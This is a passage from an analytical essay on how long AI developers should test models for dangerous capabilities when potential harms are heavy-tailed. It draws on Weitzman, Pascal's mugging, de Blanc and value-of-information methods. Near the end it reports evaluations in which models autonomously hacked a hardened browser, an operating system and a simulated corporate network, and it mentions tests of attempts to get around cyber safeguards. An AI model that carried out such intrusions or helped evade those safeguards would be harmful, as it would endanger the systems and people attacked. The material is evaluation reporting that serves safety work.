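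People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less of it. In Weitzman's model, its value is C^(−η) = exp(−ηY), where η is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. As Y falls, this value rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power of |Y|. The exponential growth eventually outweighs the decline in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite for every finite N and k, even though the average of Y can be finite.

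Averaging bell curves over an unknown spread gives a power-law tail, in the same way that averaging exponential curves over an unknown detection rate gave slow, power-law detection curves.

### Why more data does not cure it

The theorem applies most directly if Y is the logarithm of the harm from a miss. With a known σ, the mean harm is then always finite and equals the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). The mean is 1.6 times the median if σ is 1, 90 times if σ is 3, and about 270,000 times if σ is 5.

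If σ is unknown, the developer has to average those multipliers over its possible values, weighting each by its probability. The multiplier grows as exp(σ²/2) and the probability falls as σ^(−(N+k)). Their product shrinks until σ reaches about 10 when N + k is 100, or about 100 when N + k is 10,000, and then grows without bound. More data raises the σ at which this growth begins but never prevents it.

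This is pointwise but non-uniform convergence. For any particular value of Y, the predicted probability comes as close as you like to the true one with enough observations. But for any fixed number of observations, the Student-t distribution makes extreme enough values many times too probable, and those values determine the average.

Limiting the loss would make the average finite, and Weitzman does this by setting a floor under consumption. Enough data would then bring the estimate close to the true average. But the amount needed depends on the limit, and no amount is enough for every limit. A developer who is unsure whether the worst case is $1 trillion or $1 million trillion therefore can't know when they have enough data.

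### From climate studies to capability tests

Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other catastrophes to which the theorem might apply. He judges each by the size of N + k, which represents how much people know from data and prior theory combined. Astronomers have a lot of data on asteroid orbits and past collisions. Prior theory is fairly strong for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried and rejected countless genetic changes. He thinks both data and theory are weak for climate change.

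The chance of extreme harm is probably even harder to estimate for a new dangerous capability than for climate change. Weitzman could draw on 22 published studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which on average gave a 5% chance of more than 7°C. Developers have hardly any comparable evidence for an untried capability.

Capability tests reveal whether the model has the capability. Clean results make it less likely that the capability is present, but they do not increase N, which counts observations that reveal the spread of possible harms. To raise N, the developer would have to study the harm itself, for instance by looking at past incidents or at how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

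Economists have also disputed what the theorem implies for policy. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews an objection by Horowitz and Lange and by Karp. They argue that the infinite value the theorem gives to the first unit of protection does not necessarily mean society should spend everything it has. If people today could send a fixed amount of consumption to the future with certainty, future consumption could never fall to zero, and the best amount to send would be finite.

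Millner agrees with the mathematics but doubts that any climate policy offers such certainty. He proposes a model in which cutting emissions makes extreme temperatures rarer. The best policy is finite if the cuts thin the tail enough; otherwise, expected welfare is undefined whatever society spends. In one example, the density of the temperature distribution and future consumption are both inversely proportional to the square of the temperature rise. Expected welfare then exists only if η is below 1.5, but Weitzman prefers a value of about 2.

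In the basic model, capability testing falls into Millner's worst case because it multiplies the probability of every harm by the same factor, S(n), and leaves α unchanged. Other precautions might raise α by making the largest harms rarer relative to moderate ones. The ability to withdraw a model quickly after the first signs of misuse is a plausible example.

Climate research gives that approach some support. Conte and Kelly conclude that "learning does not make a fat tail thin" but corrections along the way are still possible. They describe a simulation by Kelly and Tan in which a planner cuts emissions more at first, then learns from observed temperatures. The tail flattens considerably within a few decades, and policy ends up close to what it would have been under certainty. For an AI developer, this would work only if smaller incidents came before the catastrophe and left time to respond,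 and it would not work for a model that anyone could already have downloaded.

The prior is the assumption most open to challenge. Millner sees no good reason to think that growth in consumption has an unknown spread of the kind Weitzman describes, and one could say the same of harm from AI. He also points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard method for representing ignorance, leads to an exponential prior, which removes the power-law tail. That would not make the expected loss finite in the example of AI harm, because exp(σ²/2) eventually outgrows any exponential decline. The prior would have to fall about as fast as exp(−σ²/2) or rule out large values of σ. A developer can adopt such a prior, but the expected loss would then be finite because of the prior and not because of the data.

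### What another unit of testing is worth

When the expected loss is infinite, another unit of testing reduces it by infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the rule can't be used to decide whether to stop or continue.

When every plan has an infinite expected loss, comparing expected losses can't rank the plans, even when one is obviously better. The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrates this with the Petrograd game, which always pays one dollar more than the St. Petersburg gamble. Everyone should prefer it, but both games have the same infinite expectation. Likewise, if two testing plans would find exactly the same capabilities and one costs $1 million less, both still have an infinite expected loss.

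The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colyvan's solution, which is to compare the options in each possible situation and then average the differences. By this method, the Petrograd game is better than the St. Petersburg game by exactly one dollar. One more unit of testing costs $50,000 in every situation, but it prevents the whole harm in those where it finds a capability that all the earlier units missed. The average harm prevented is infinite, so one more unit is always worth running.

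This restores an answer, but the answer is to test forever. Millner reaches a similar result for climate policy. He caps the loss, finds the best policy, and then raises the cap towards infinity. If the best policies approach any limit as the cap rises, that limit is to spend everything.

Colyvan's method breaks down if further testing creates heavy-tailed risks of its own. A longer delay might give a rival time to release a less safe model, or someone might steal a version the testers had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. The difference between stopping and continuing would then average plus infinity over some situations and minus infinity over others, so the total would again be undefined. Martin Peterson found the same flaw using two games that offer a St. Petersburg gamble as a bonus, one with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 1/8. The first game is plainly better, but Colyvan's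 method can't compare them because the bonuses come in different rounds.

There is a stranger problem too. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, describe three gambles that offer exactly the same prizes with exactly the same probabilities, but which a consistent person cannot value equally. Recast as harms, they might be three AI models:

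- The first causes a St. Petersburg harm of $1 billion × 2^j, where j is the number of tosses it takes a fair coin to land heads.
- The second depends on one extra coin toss. If it lands heads, the harm is twice the first model's. If it lands tails, the harm is $2 billion.
- The third is the same as the second with heads and tails swapped.

Each model causes $2 billion of harm half the time, $4 billion a quarter of the time, and so on. However the coins land, the second and third models together cause exactly $2 billion more harm than two copies of the first. So replacing the first model with at least one of the other two must make a difference. When expected harm is infinite, knowing the possible harms and their probabilities is not always enough to determine what a change is worth.

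If the benefits of release are heavy-tailed as well, the expected value can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the payoffs alternate between gains and losses that grow with the number of coin tosses. Adding the probability-weighted payoffs in order of the number of tosses gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69. Adding them in another order can give half that, or any other number. A developer who saw no limit to either the good or the harm a model might do could face a sum of this kind, with no natural order for the terms.

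### Paying to avoid information

The previous examples are about failures of calculation. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that unbounded preferences also lead to bad choices. Their example is Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has, and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

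A stranger offers Lin $100 plus a ticket to a separate but identical gamble in exchange for her ticket. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so she expects to come out $50 ahead, and she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own gamble is still undecided, so her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would now get from the swap. She keeps her ticket and loses the $50 she spent on the trip.

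Lin could have foreseen this, because whatever the stranger's ticket won, the prize would be finite and she would refuse the swap. Her strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy, staying at home, was certain to turn out better.

A more careful person would predict her own change of mind, but that leads to a different mistake. Suppose the stranger is coming to tell Lin what her ticket has won, and will then let her swap it for the stranger's undecided ticket for $100. Lin knows that whatever she hears, she will want to swap. For now, though, the two tickets seem equally good, so swapping looks like losing $100. She would rather pay $50 to cancel the meeting, even though she could listen for free and keep her ticket.

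The same could happen to a developer choosing between two models, each with an independent St. Petersburg harm. It plans to release the first, and switching to the second would cost an extra $100 million. A free study would reveal exactly how much harm the second would do. Whatever finite figure the study found, the developer would then switch. Before the study, switching looks like a waste of $100 million, so the developer would pay $50 million to prevent the study.

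I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility does not rule out this problem, because it assumes finite expected utilities. The problem also requires evidence with infinitely many possible results, so a pass-or-fail test could not cause it, provided the developer's preferences are otherwise orthodox. It might arise from a study of how large the harm could be, if the possible answers have no upper limit.

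Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to a rule she breaks, the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The rule applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If option Q is at least as good as option P in every case, then Q is at least as good overall. If Q is also strictly better in at least one case, it is strictly better overall. When the number of cases is finite, this is equivalent to the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a central part of standard decision theory.

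Lin can't satisfy the endless version of the principle. Given any particular result for either her ticket or the stranger's, she prefers the other ticket, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

Some philosophers reject the argument rather than Lin's preferences. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a person can make a losing series of choices without being irrational at any step. In Lin's case, her earlier self cannot control what her later self will do. On the related time-slice view, a person's choices at different times are like the moves of two players in a game, who can each act rationally and still bring about a bad result for both. If so, Lin's $50 loss is not evidence against valuing money without limit.

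Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence does not depend on infinity. Philosophers commonly defend Savage's principle by showing that people who break it choose dominated strategies or pay to avoid information. If these arguments fail in Lin's case, they also fail in finite cases, and standard decision theory loses some of its best support. The reply is persuasive against anyone who uses these arguments to justify maximising expected utility, but not against someone who rejects them in every case.

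Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also note that when there are infinitely many strategies, every one of them may be dominated by another, and a person can hardly be at fault for choosing a dominated one. This applies to a developer who must choose how long to test, though it does not excuse Lin, since nothing dominates staying at home. If one more unit of testing is always worth running, every stopping point is worse than a later one, but never stopping means never releasing the model.

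Russell and Isaacs prove that the principle rules out any endless series of outcomes in which each is at least twice as bad as the one before. A developer who accepted it could not hold that harm gets worse in proportion to the number of people affected, without limit. Russell and Isaacs find preferences of that kind hard to condemn. Their example is a man who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if it offered enough extra years. He seems perfectly reasonable, but he is open to the same mistakes as Lin. They are especially moved by versions about saving large numbers of people from harm, and they write of the conflict as a whole, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think."

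## Pascal's mugging and how fast probability falls as the claimed harm grows

An expected loss is infinite only if probability falls too slowly as the harm grows. One response is to assign lower probabilities to extreme harms, on the grounds that nobody should give them so much weight without evidence. Much of the debate about this concerns Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger exploits someone who maximises expected utility.

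### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, worried about AI systems that use Solomonoff induction. This formal method of prediction bases a hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a threat that took 1,000 bits to describe would start at about 10^(−301). But 3^^^^3 takes very few bits to describe and is so large that multiplying it by 10^(−301) makes almost no difference. The threatened harm can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

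*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. At first, Pascal sensibly gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming back with ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of bringing 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the man has the money. The mugger then claims magic powers that would let him keep any promise, however large. Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep his promise.

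Pascal's answer is a mistake because it fixes the probability regardless of how much the mugger promises. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers a huge but finite payoff of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At the probability Pascal gave, the expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

If harm h_j has probability p_j, the expected loss is finite only if the products p_j h_j shrink towards zero, so probability has to fall faster than harm rises. Even then, the expected loss can still be infinite. For example, if the harm doubles at each step and the probability is proportional to 2^(−j)/j, the products are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

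Equally strange stories can point the other way, since the stranger might kill those people only if someone pays. With finite stakes, these stories cancel the threat only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh every other consideration. Yudkowsky does accept a reply of this kind to Pascal's original wager about God, where all the payoffs are infinite and different gods would reward opposite choices.

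### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this problem is general. The agent in the proof treats its environment as an unknown function and gives some probability to every computable function that fits its observations. Each probability must stay above some positive computable function of the hypothesis's program. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any action it has not yet tried is undefined.

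The proof uses a sequence, B(j), defined as the largest output that any of the first j programs produces for the action in question, ignoring programs that never finish. B(j) grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructs hypotheses whose utilities are at least as large as B(j), while their probabilities shrink no faster than one divided by a computable function. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum cannot converge.

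*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If there is no computable limit to how bad that sequence could be, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. More observations do not help, because any hypothesis that correctly predicted them is at least as probable afterwards as before. For example, a clean capability test cannot count against the hypothesis that the model will pass every test and then do enormous harm.

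De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion: the agent could care about something other than its perceptions, have a utility function that no computer could calculate, rule out some computable environments, or have bounded utility, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest. A developer presumably cares about actual harm and not just its own perceptions, so the 2009 theorem does not strictly apply. That removes the proof that the expected loss is infinite or undefined, but the developer would still need a reason to think it is finite.

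*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead keeps utility unbounded and uses an extended number system to give many infinite expectations precise sizes. A chance p of a St. Petersburg gamble is worth p log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number. On this approach, 30 clean units of testing cut an infinite expected loss to a twentieth of its size. But, as with Colyvan's method, the developer would never stop testing.

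### Penalising claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different solution in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others. The chance that you are one of those few should therefore be roughly one in 3^^^^3, which cancels out the size of the threat. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* calls this a leverage penalty.

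Suppose N lives depend on one person under a hypothesis that would have probability q without the penalty. The penalty lowers that probability to q/N, so the hypothesis adds only q to the expected number of deaths. The values of q for all hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the expected number of deaths is finite even if N has no upper limit. This avoids de Blanc's result because the probability now depends on the harm, and no computable function stays below that probability for every hypothesis.

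In the running example, suppose the $1,000 trillion harm and the $1 billion harm each have a probability of 1% before the developer applies a similar penalty to money. The larger harm is a million times as big, so the penalty divides its probability by a million, to one in 100 million. It then adds $10 million to the expected loss, the same as the smaller harm, and testing stops after 37 units.

Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead us to dismiss such a hypothesis even when there was good reason to take it seriously. In his 2007 post, he raised a similar doubt about penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Such a penalty would solve the mugging, but it might also imply that the galaxies are probably lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

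An AI developer can have enough evidence to overcome the penalty for harms of a realistic size. Correctly predicting 30 coin tosses would provide about enough evidence to offset a penalty of one in a billion. A company that has trained a leading model, and can see who will use it and what it can attack, may well have stronger evidence than that of its own influence. The penalty therefore does little to reduce concern about harm to people alive today. The company has no comparable evidence that its decision affects 3^^^^3 people, so the penalty still justifies dismissing the mugger's threat.

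### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Another fix is to treat the claimed harm as an unreliable measurement. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell and written by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, begins with an example about restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. Three reviews are weak evidence, so the best guess for the second restaurant should stay close to the average for all restaurants.

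The same reasoning applies to estimates of how much good or harm an action would do. Suppose experience suggests that the values of such actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ0. A new estimate V has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σe. Bayes' rule gives an adjusted estimate of

Vσ0²/(σ0² + σe²)

In the mugging, the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, so σe = V. With σ0 = 1, the formula becomes V/(1 + V²). An estimate of 10 shrinks to 0.099 and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001, so a more extravagant threat deserves less attention. Karnofsky points out that this correction is far larger than the usual concession that an argument is 99.99% likely to be wrong, which a large enough estimate can always outweigh.

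The adjusted estimate falls towards zero for larger claims only if the error, σe, grows faster than the square root of V. If σe stayed at 10 however large the claim was, an estimate of 1,000 would shrink only to 9.9, and larger claims would always produce larger adjusted estimates.

The shape of the prior matters too. Karnofsky says the analysis also works on logarithms, which suits quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. But if the prior and the error are equally wide on that scale, the adjusted median is the square root of the estimate, with both measured as multiples of the prior's median. A claim of 1 million times the prior's median then shrinks to 1,000 times, and the mugger can still win by naming a larger number. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a log-normal prior is right for the mugging.

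In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers errors in judging the probability that a mugger is honest. In one example, half the muggers have a 10^(−16) chance of being honest and half have a 10^(−20) chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which, so he should use the average, about 5 × 10^(−17), however honest each one seems. Each mugger offers a reward that would give Pascal an expected profit of 50% if his impression of that mugger were right. Using the average, an offer based on the higher probability is worth only 0.75 times its price, while one based on the lower probability is worth 7,500 times its price. Pascal should therefore plan to turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Russell also finds that more realistic errors can justify a large discount, but always a finite one, so some offers are still big enough to accept.

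A developer could use the same method when unsure whether the $1,000 trillion scenario has a probability of one in ten million or one in a billion. If both seem equally plausible, the average is about one in 20 million, and testing stops after 48 units. Averaging is better than choosing one arbitrarily, but the larger guess almost entirely determines the average.

### Why Karnofsky and Weitzman disagree

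Karnofsky's approach gives less weight to an estimate of extreme harm when the estimate is vaguer. Weitzman's dismal theorem implies nearly the reverse, that extreme outcomes matter more when we know less about how widely outcomes vary. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but Karnofsky assumes a normal prior whose spread is already known from experience, while Weitzman treats the spread as unknown, which gives the prior a power-law tail.

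We can put a Weitzman-style tail into Karnofsky's calculation. If the prior has a power-law tail with exponent α, and the error is still as large as the estimate, the adjusted estimate for large V is proportional to V^(1−α) when α is below 2. As the claim grows, the adjusted estimate rises without limit if α is below 1, levels off if α is 1, and falls only if α is above 1, which is also the condition for a finite average harm. With a Cauchy prior (a bell-shaped curve with α = 1, centred on 0, with half its probability between −1 and 1), an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.95 instead of 0.001.

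Karnofsky is probably right about the mugger, because people have long experience of strangers who want money, and that experience justifies a great deal of scepticism. But he also says that a prior requires a reference class, a set of similar cases to learn from, and that people can reasonably dispute which class to use. A developer judging the harm from a new capability has few similar cases, and estimates of α for other kinds of disaster are often at or below 1.

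### Whether a missed capability is a mugging

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with low probabilities and high stakes. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to a critic of work on AI risk, says that the field doesn't depend on such arguments or use them very often.

A Pascal's mugging can rest on a plausible story. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Whether an argument is a mugging depends on how small the probability is and whether any evidence bears on it. Worrying that a new model has a dangerous capability is not a mugging by that standard, because developers and governments have recently found such capabilities several times.

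OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber, and by September 2026 it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. These safeguards were more burdensome and less reliable than the basic model assumes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, so other protections had to handle the rest.

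In AISI tests published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network Zero Energy on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. AISI's chief executive said they had expected breaking in to take much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

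The test conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones. The safeguards were disabled, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip an early stage of the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. But AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results further. The tests are strong evidence that the models have a dangerous capability, but they reveal little about how much damage it would do.

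Different tests of the same model can also suggest different limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones in a set based on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the Hard challenges. Someone who saw only the Elite results might have underestimated a model that later broke into Zero Energy every time it finished a run.

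The evidence in biology is less clear. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, for existing chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

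These cases suggest that a π of 1% may be too low for a leading model in cyber, though they don't give a precise value. If π were 50%, the developer in the running example would stop after 69 units instead of 30, at a cost of $3.45 million. The residual probability would again be about 0.05%. Ordinary expected-loss reasoning handles this risk well without invoking tiny probabilities or unlimited harms.

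The $1,000 trillion scenario is much closer to a Pascal's mugging. Evidence that a model can break into a network makes the scenario's first step more likely, but it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of the whole scenario. A developer can take the capability seriously without accepting every worst-case figure someone proposes.

### The effort a thin-tailed prior would justify

A thin-tailed prior gives a definite stopping point even if harm has no upper limit. Suppose the capability has the original 1% chance of being present and a miss would cause at least $1 billion of harm. Above that minimum, the chance of harm exceeding a given amount halves with each additional $1 billion. The median harm is then $2 billion and the mean is about $2.4 billion. With the exponential detection curve, testing stops after 39 units and costs $1.95 million.

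The Pareto distributions with α = 1.01 and α = 1 have about the same median, so data on typical harms would not distinguish these three priors. They differ most in the chance of extreme harm. A miss has a 0.1% chance of causing more than $1 trillion of harm under the Pareto prior with α = 1, compared with less than one in 10^300 under the thin-tailed prior.

A developer might reasonably think a thin tail more likely than a thick one, but the expected loss is infinite unless they completely rule out a tail exponent α of 1 or less. No evidence about AI models could justify ruling that out, and the records of other disasters count against doing so.

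## Withholding the model and other uses of the money

The argument for endless testing usually assumes that the developer will release the model when testing ends. But the developer could withhold it and give up the value of release, B, which is $500 million in the running example. If withholding removes the risk, testing can never be worth more than $500 million, even when the expected loss from a missed capability is infinite.

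### The most that testing can be worth

Before any testing, the developer can release the model, with an expected loss of πL, or withhold it, at a cost of B. The cheaper option costs

min(πL, B)

Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the capability is present. If the capability is absent, the developer releases the model and loses nothing. If it is present, the developer adds safeguards before release, which costs almost nothing in the basic model. The developer avoids the loss in both cases, so the test is worth min(πL, B). A real test is worth less because it can miss the capability.

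For a $1 billion loss, this limit is $10 million, as before. It rises with L until L reaches $50 billion, where πL equals B, and stays at $500 million for larger losses. At $50,000 a unit, $500 million buys 10,000 units, so no loss, however large, could justify more testing than that. If safeguards did not work, a developer who found the capability would have to withhold the model, and the limit for large losses would fall slightly, to $495 million.

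Health economists use the same calculation, which they call the value of perfect information, to decide whether more research is worth funding. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy to halve air pollution from transport, which is worth adopting only if it would prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so on current evidence the policy is not worth adopting. But the plausible range is about 120 to 800, and research is valuable because it could change the decision by showing that the true figure is above 500.

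*Value of information*, an interim analysis of a clinical trial in older patients, warns against spending up to this limit, the value of perfect information, on research, because real data rarely remove all the uncertainty. In the running example, with a $50 billion loss and the exponential detection curve, the developer should stop after 69 units of testing. These cost about $3.5 million, less than a hundredth of the limit.

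### When no result would justify release

Once the developer can withhold the model, a test is useful only if some result would lead to release. After n clean units, the probability that the capability is present is

q = πS(n)/(1 − π + πS(n))

The developer should release the model only if qL is less than B.

With the 5% floor, q never falls below about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,980, however long the testing continues. Dividing $500 million by that probability gives about $990 billion. If a miss would cost more than that, no number of clean results would justify release.

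A developer in this position might still release the AI model after finding the capability, since the basic model assumes that safeguards then remove the danger. But with a loss of $990 billion, release is worthwhile only if the safeguards fail less than about once in 2,000 times. If they are less reliable than that, the developer will withhold the AI model whatever the tests find, so testing is worthless. If they are reliable enough, testing could be worth up to πB, or $5 million, but the developer would then release only the models in which it had found the dangerous capability, which is a strange policy.

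The power-law curve has no floor, but reducing the risk eventually costs too much. With a = 1 and s = 10, withholding the model becomes the better choice once L exceeds about $12.5 trillion. At that point, the developer would spend $250 million on about 5,000 units of testing and still face an expected loss of $250 million, for a total of $500 million, which equals the value of release. On the exponential curve, testing remains worthwhile until L exceeds about $10^441.

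The table shows the value of testing minus its cost. It leaves out the small value of finding a capability that the developer could make safe in a model it would otherwise withhold.

| Loss from a miss | Perfect, free test | Exponential | Power law | Exponential with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $8 million | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $496 million | $469 million | $471 million |
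| $500 billion | $500 million | $495 million | $400 million | $245 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $495 million | $359 million | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $500 million | $493 million | $53 million | $0 |
| $1,000 trillion | $500 million | $491 million | $0 | $0 |

With the power law or the floor, testing is worth most when the loss is large enough to make releasing without testing unattractive, but small enough that a clean result would make release acceptable.

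If the expected loss is infinite, no number of clean units can bring qL below B, so the rule that seemed to require endless testing actually requires the developer to withhold the model without testing it. The same holds for any model with even a minute chance of such a loss, so a developer who followed the rule might never release anything.

### When withholding is dangerous too

These calculations assume that the developer can withhold the model safely at a known cost. Even a short delay can be expensive. Suppose the $500 million is one year's benefit, lost hour by hour while testing continues. Each hour of delay then costs about $57,000. If one unit of testing takes an hour, its full cost is about $107,000, and for a $1 billion loss testing stops after 22 units instead of 30. If each unit takes a day and the developer can't run several at once, even the first unit costs more than it saves.

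A long delay to AI in general might lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the status quo is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent many of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

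Bostrom also models waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves quickly, because the risk soon falls, and also if safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Here Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In earlier work that also counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely.

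Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for moving quickly "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's model counts, and he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom's figures describe the launch of superintelligence, and delaying one model by a few weeks might barely change when that happens. Even so, the figures show why a developer might doubt that B has an upper limit. If the benefits of release could be unlimited, so could the loss from withholding the model, and the value of testing would no longer have an upper limit.

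Withholding can also be dangerous if less careful developers carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has therefore dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

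We can add this risk to the model. Let r be the extra probability of an equally bad catastrophe if the developer withholds the model, and suppose that a safe release would avoid it. Withholding then costs B + rL, so testing can be worth up to

min(πL, B + rL)

This limit grows with L. If r is 0.1%, the limit is $1.5 billion for a $1 trillion loss and about $1 trillion for a $1,000 trillion loss. The extra risk also changes the decision for the developer whose detection curve has a 5% floor. Thorough testing leaves a residual probability of about 0.05%, which is lower than the 0.1% risk from withholding, so the developer should test and release the model however large L is. If r were 0.02%, withholding would again be better for large enough losses. Nobody can measure r that precisely, and a company that wants to release its model has a commercial reason to choose a high figure. If both dangers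 have infinite expected losses, comparing averages cannot show which choice is better.

Whether withholding prevents harm depends on who else can get a similar model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a system useful for both attack and defence. Well-funded attackers might steal it, copy its abilities through a public service or use a foreign equivalent, while many defenders have no such options. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year of withholding, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one.

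This doesn't make release the better policy, because release would also give the model to many less skilled attackers who would otherwise have no substitute, and a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Users of Commey's model must supply L, the loss from a catastrophe, so it cannot help a developer who does not know that value.

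The developer may be able to release the model to defenders first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a race in which defenders try to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. Giving both sides a better model at the same time produces more attacks and hardly helps the defenders, whereas giving it to defenders first lets them patch flaws while attackers still have the older model.

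Landolt and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. In their model, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. On a scale where a fully exposed flaw does one unit of damage a week, defenders gain 3.48 units, against a loss of 1.2 units from the delay.

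The 24-week figure is only illustrative. Landolt and colleagues chose the loss from delay from a range in which the timing decision was not trivial, and estimated the models' abilities using a panel of simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. But giving defenders early access is a plausible way to obtain some of the value of release while testing continues, which reduces the loss from delaying the full release.

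### Harm caused by testing

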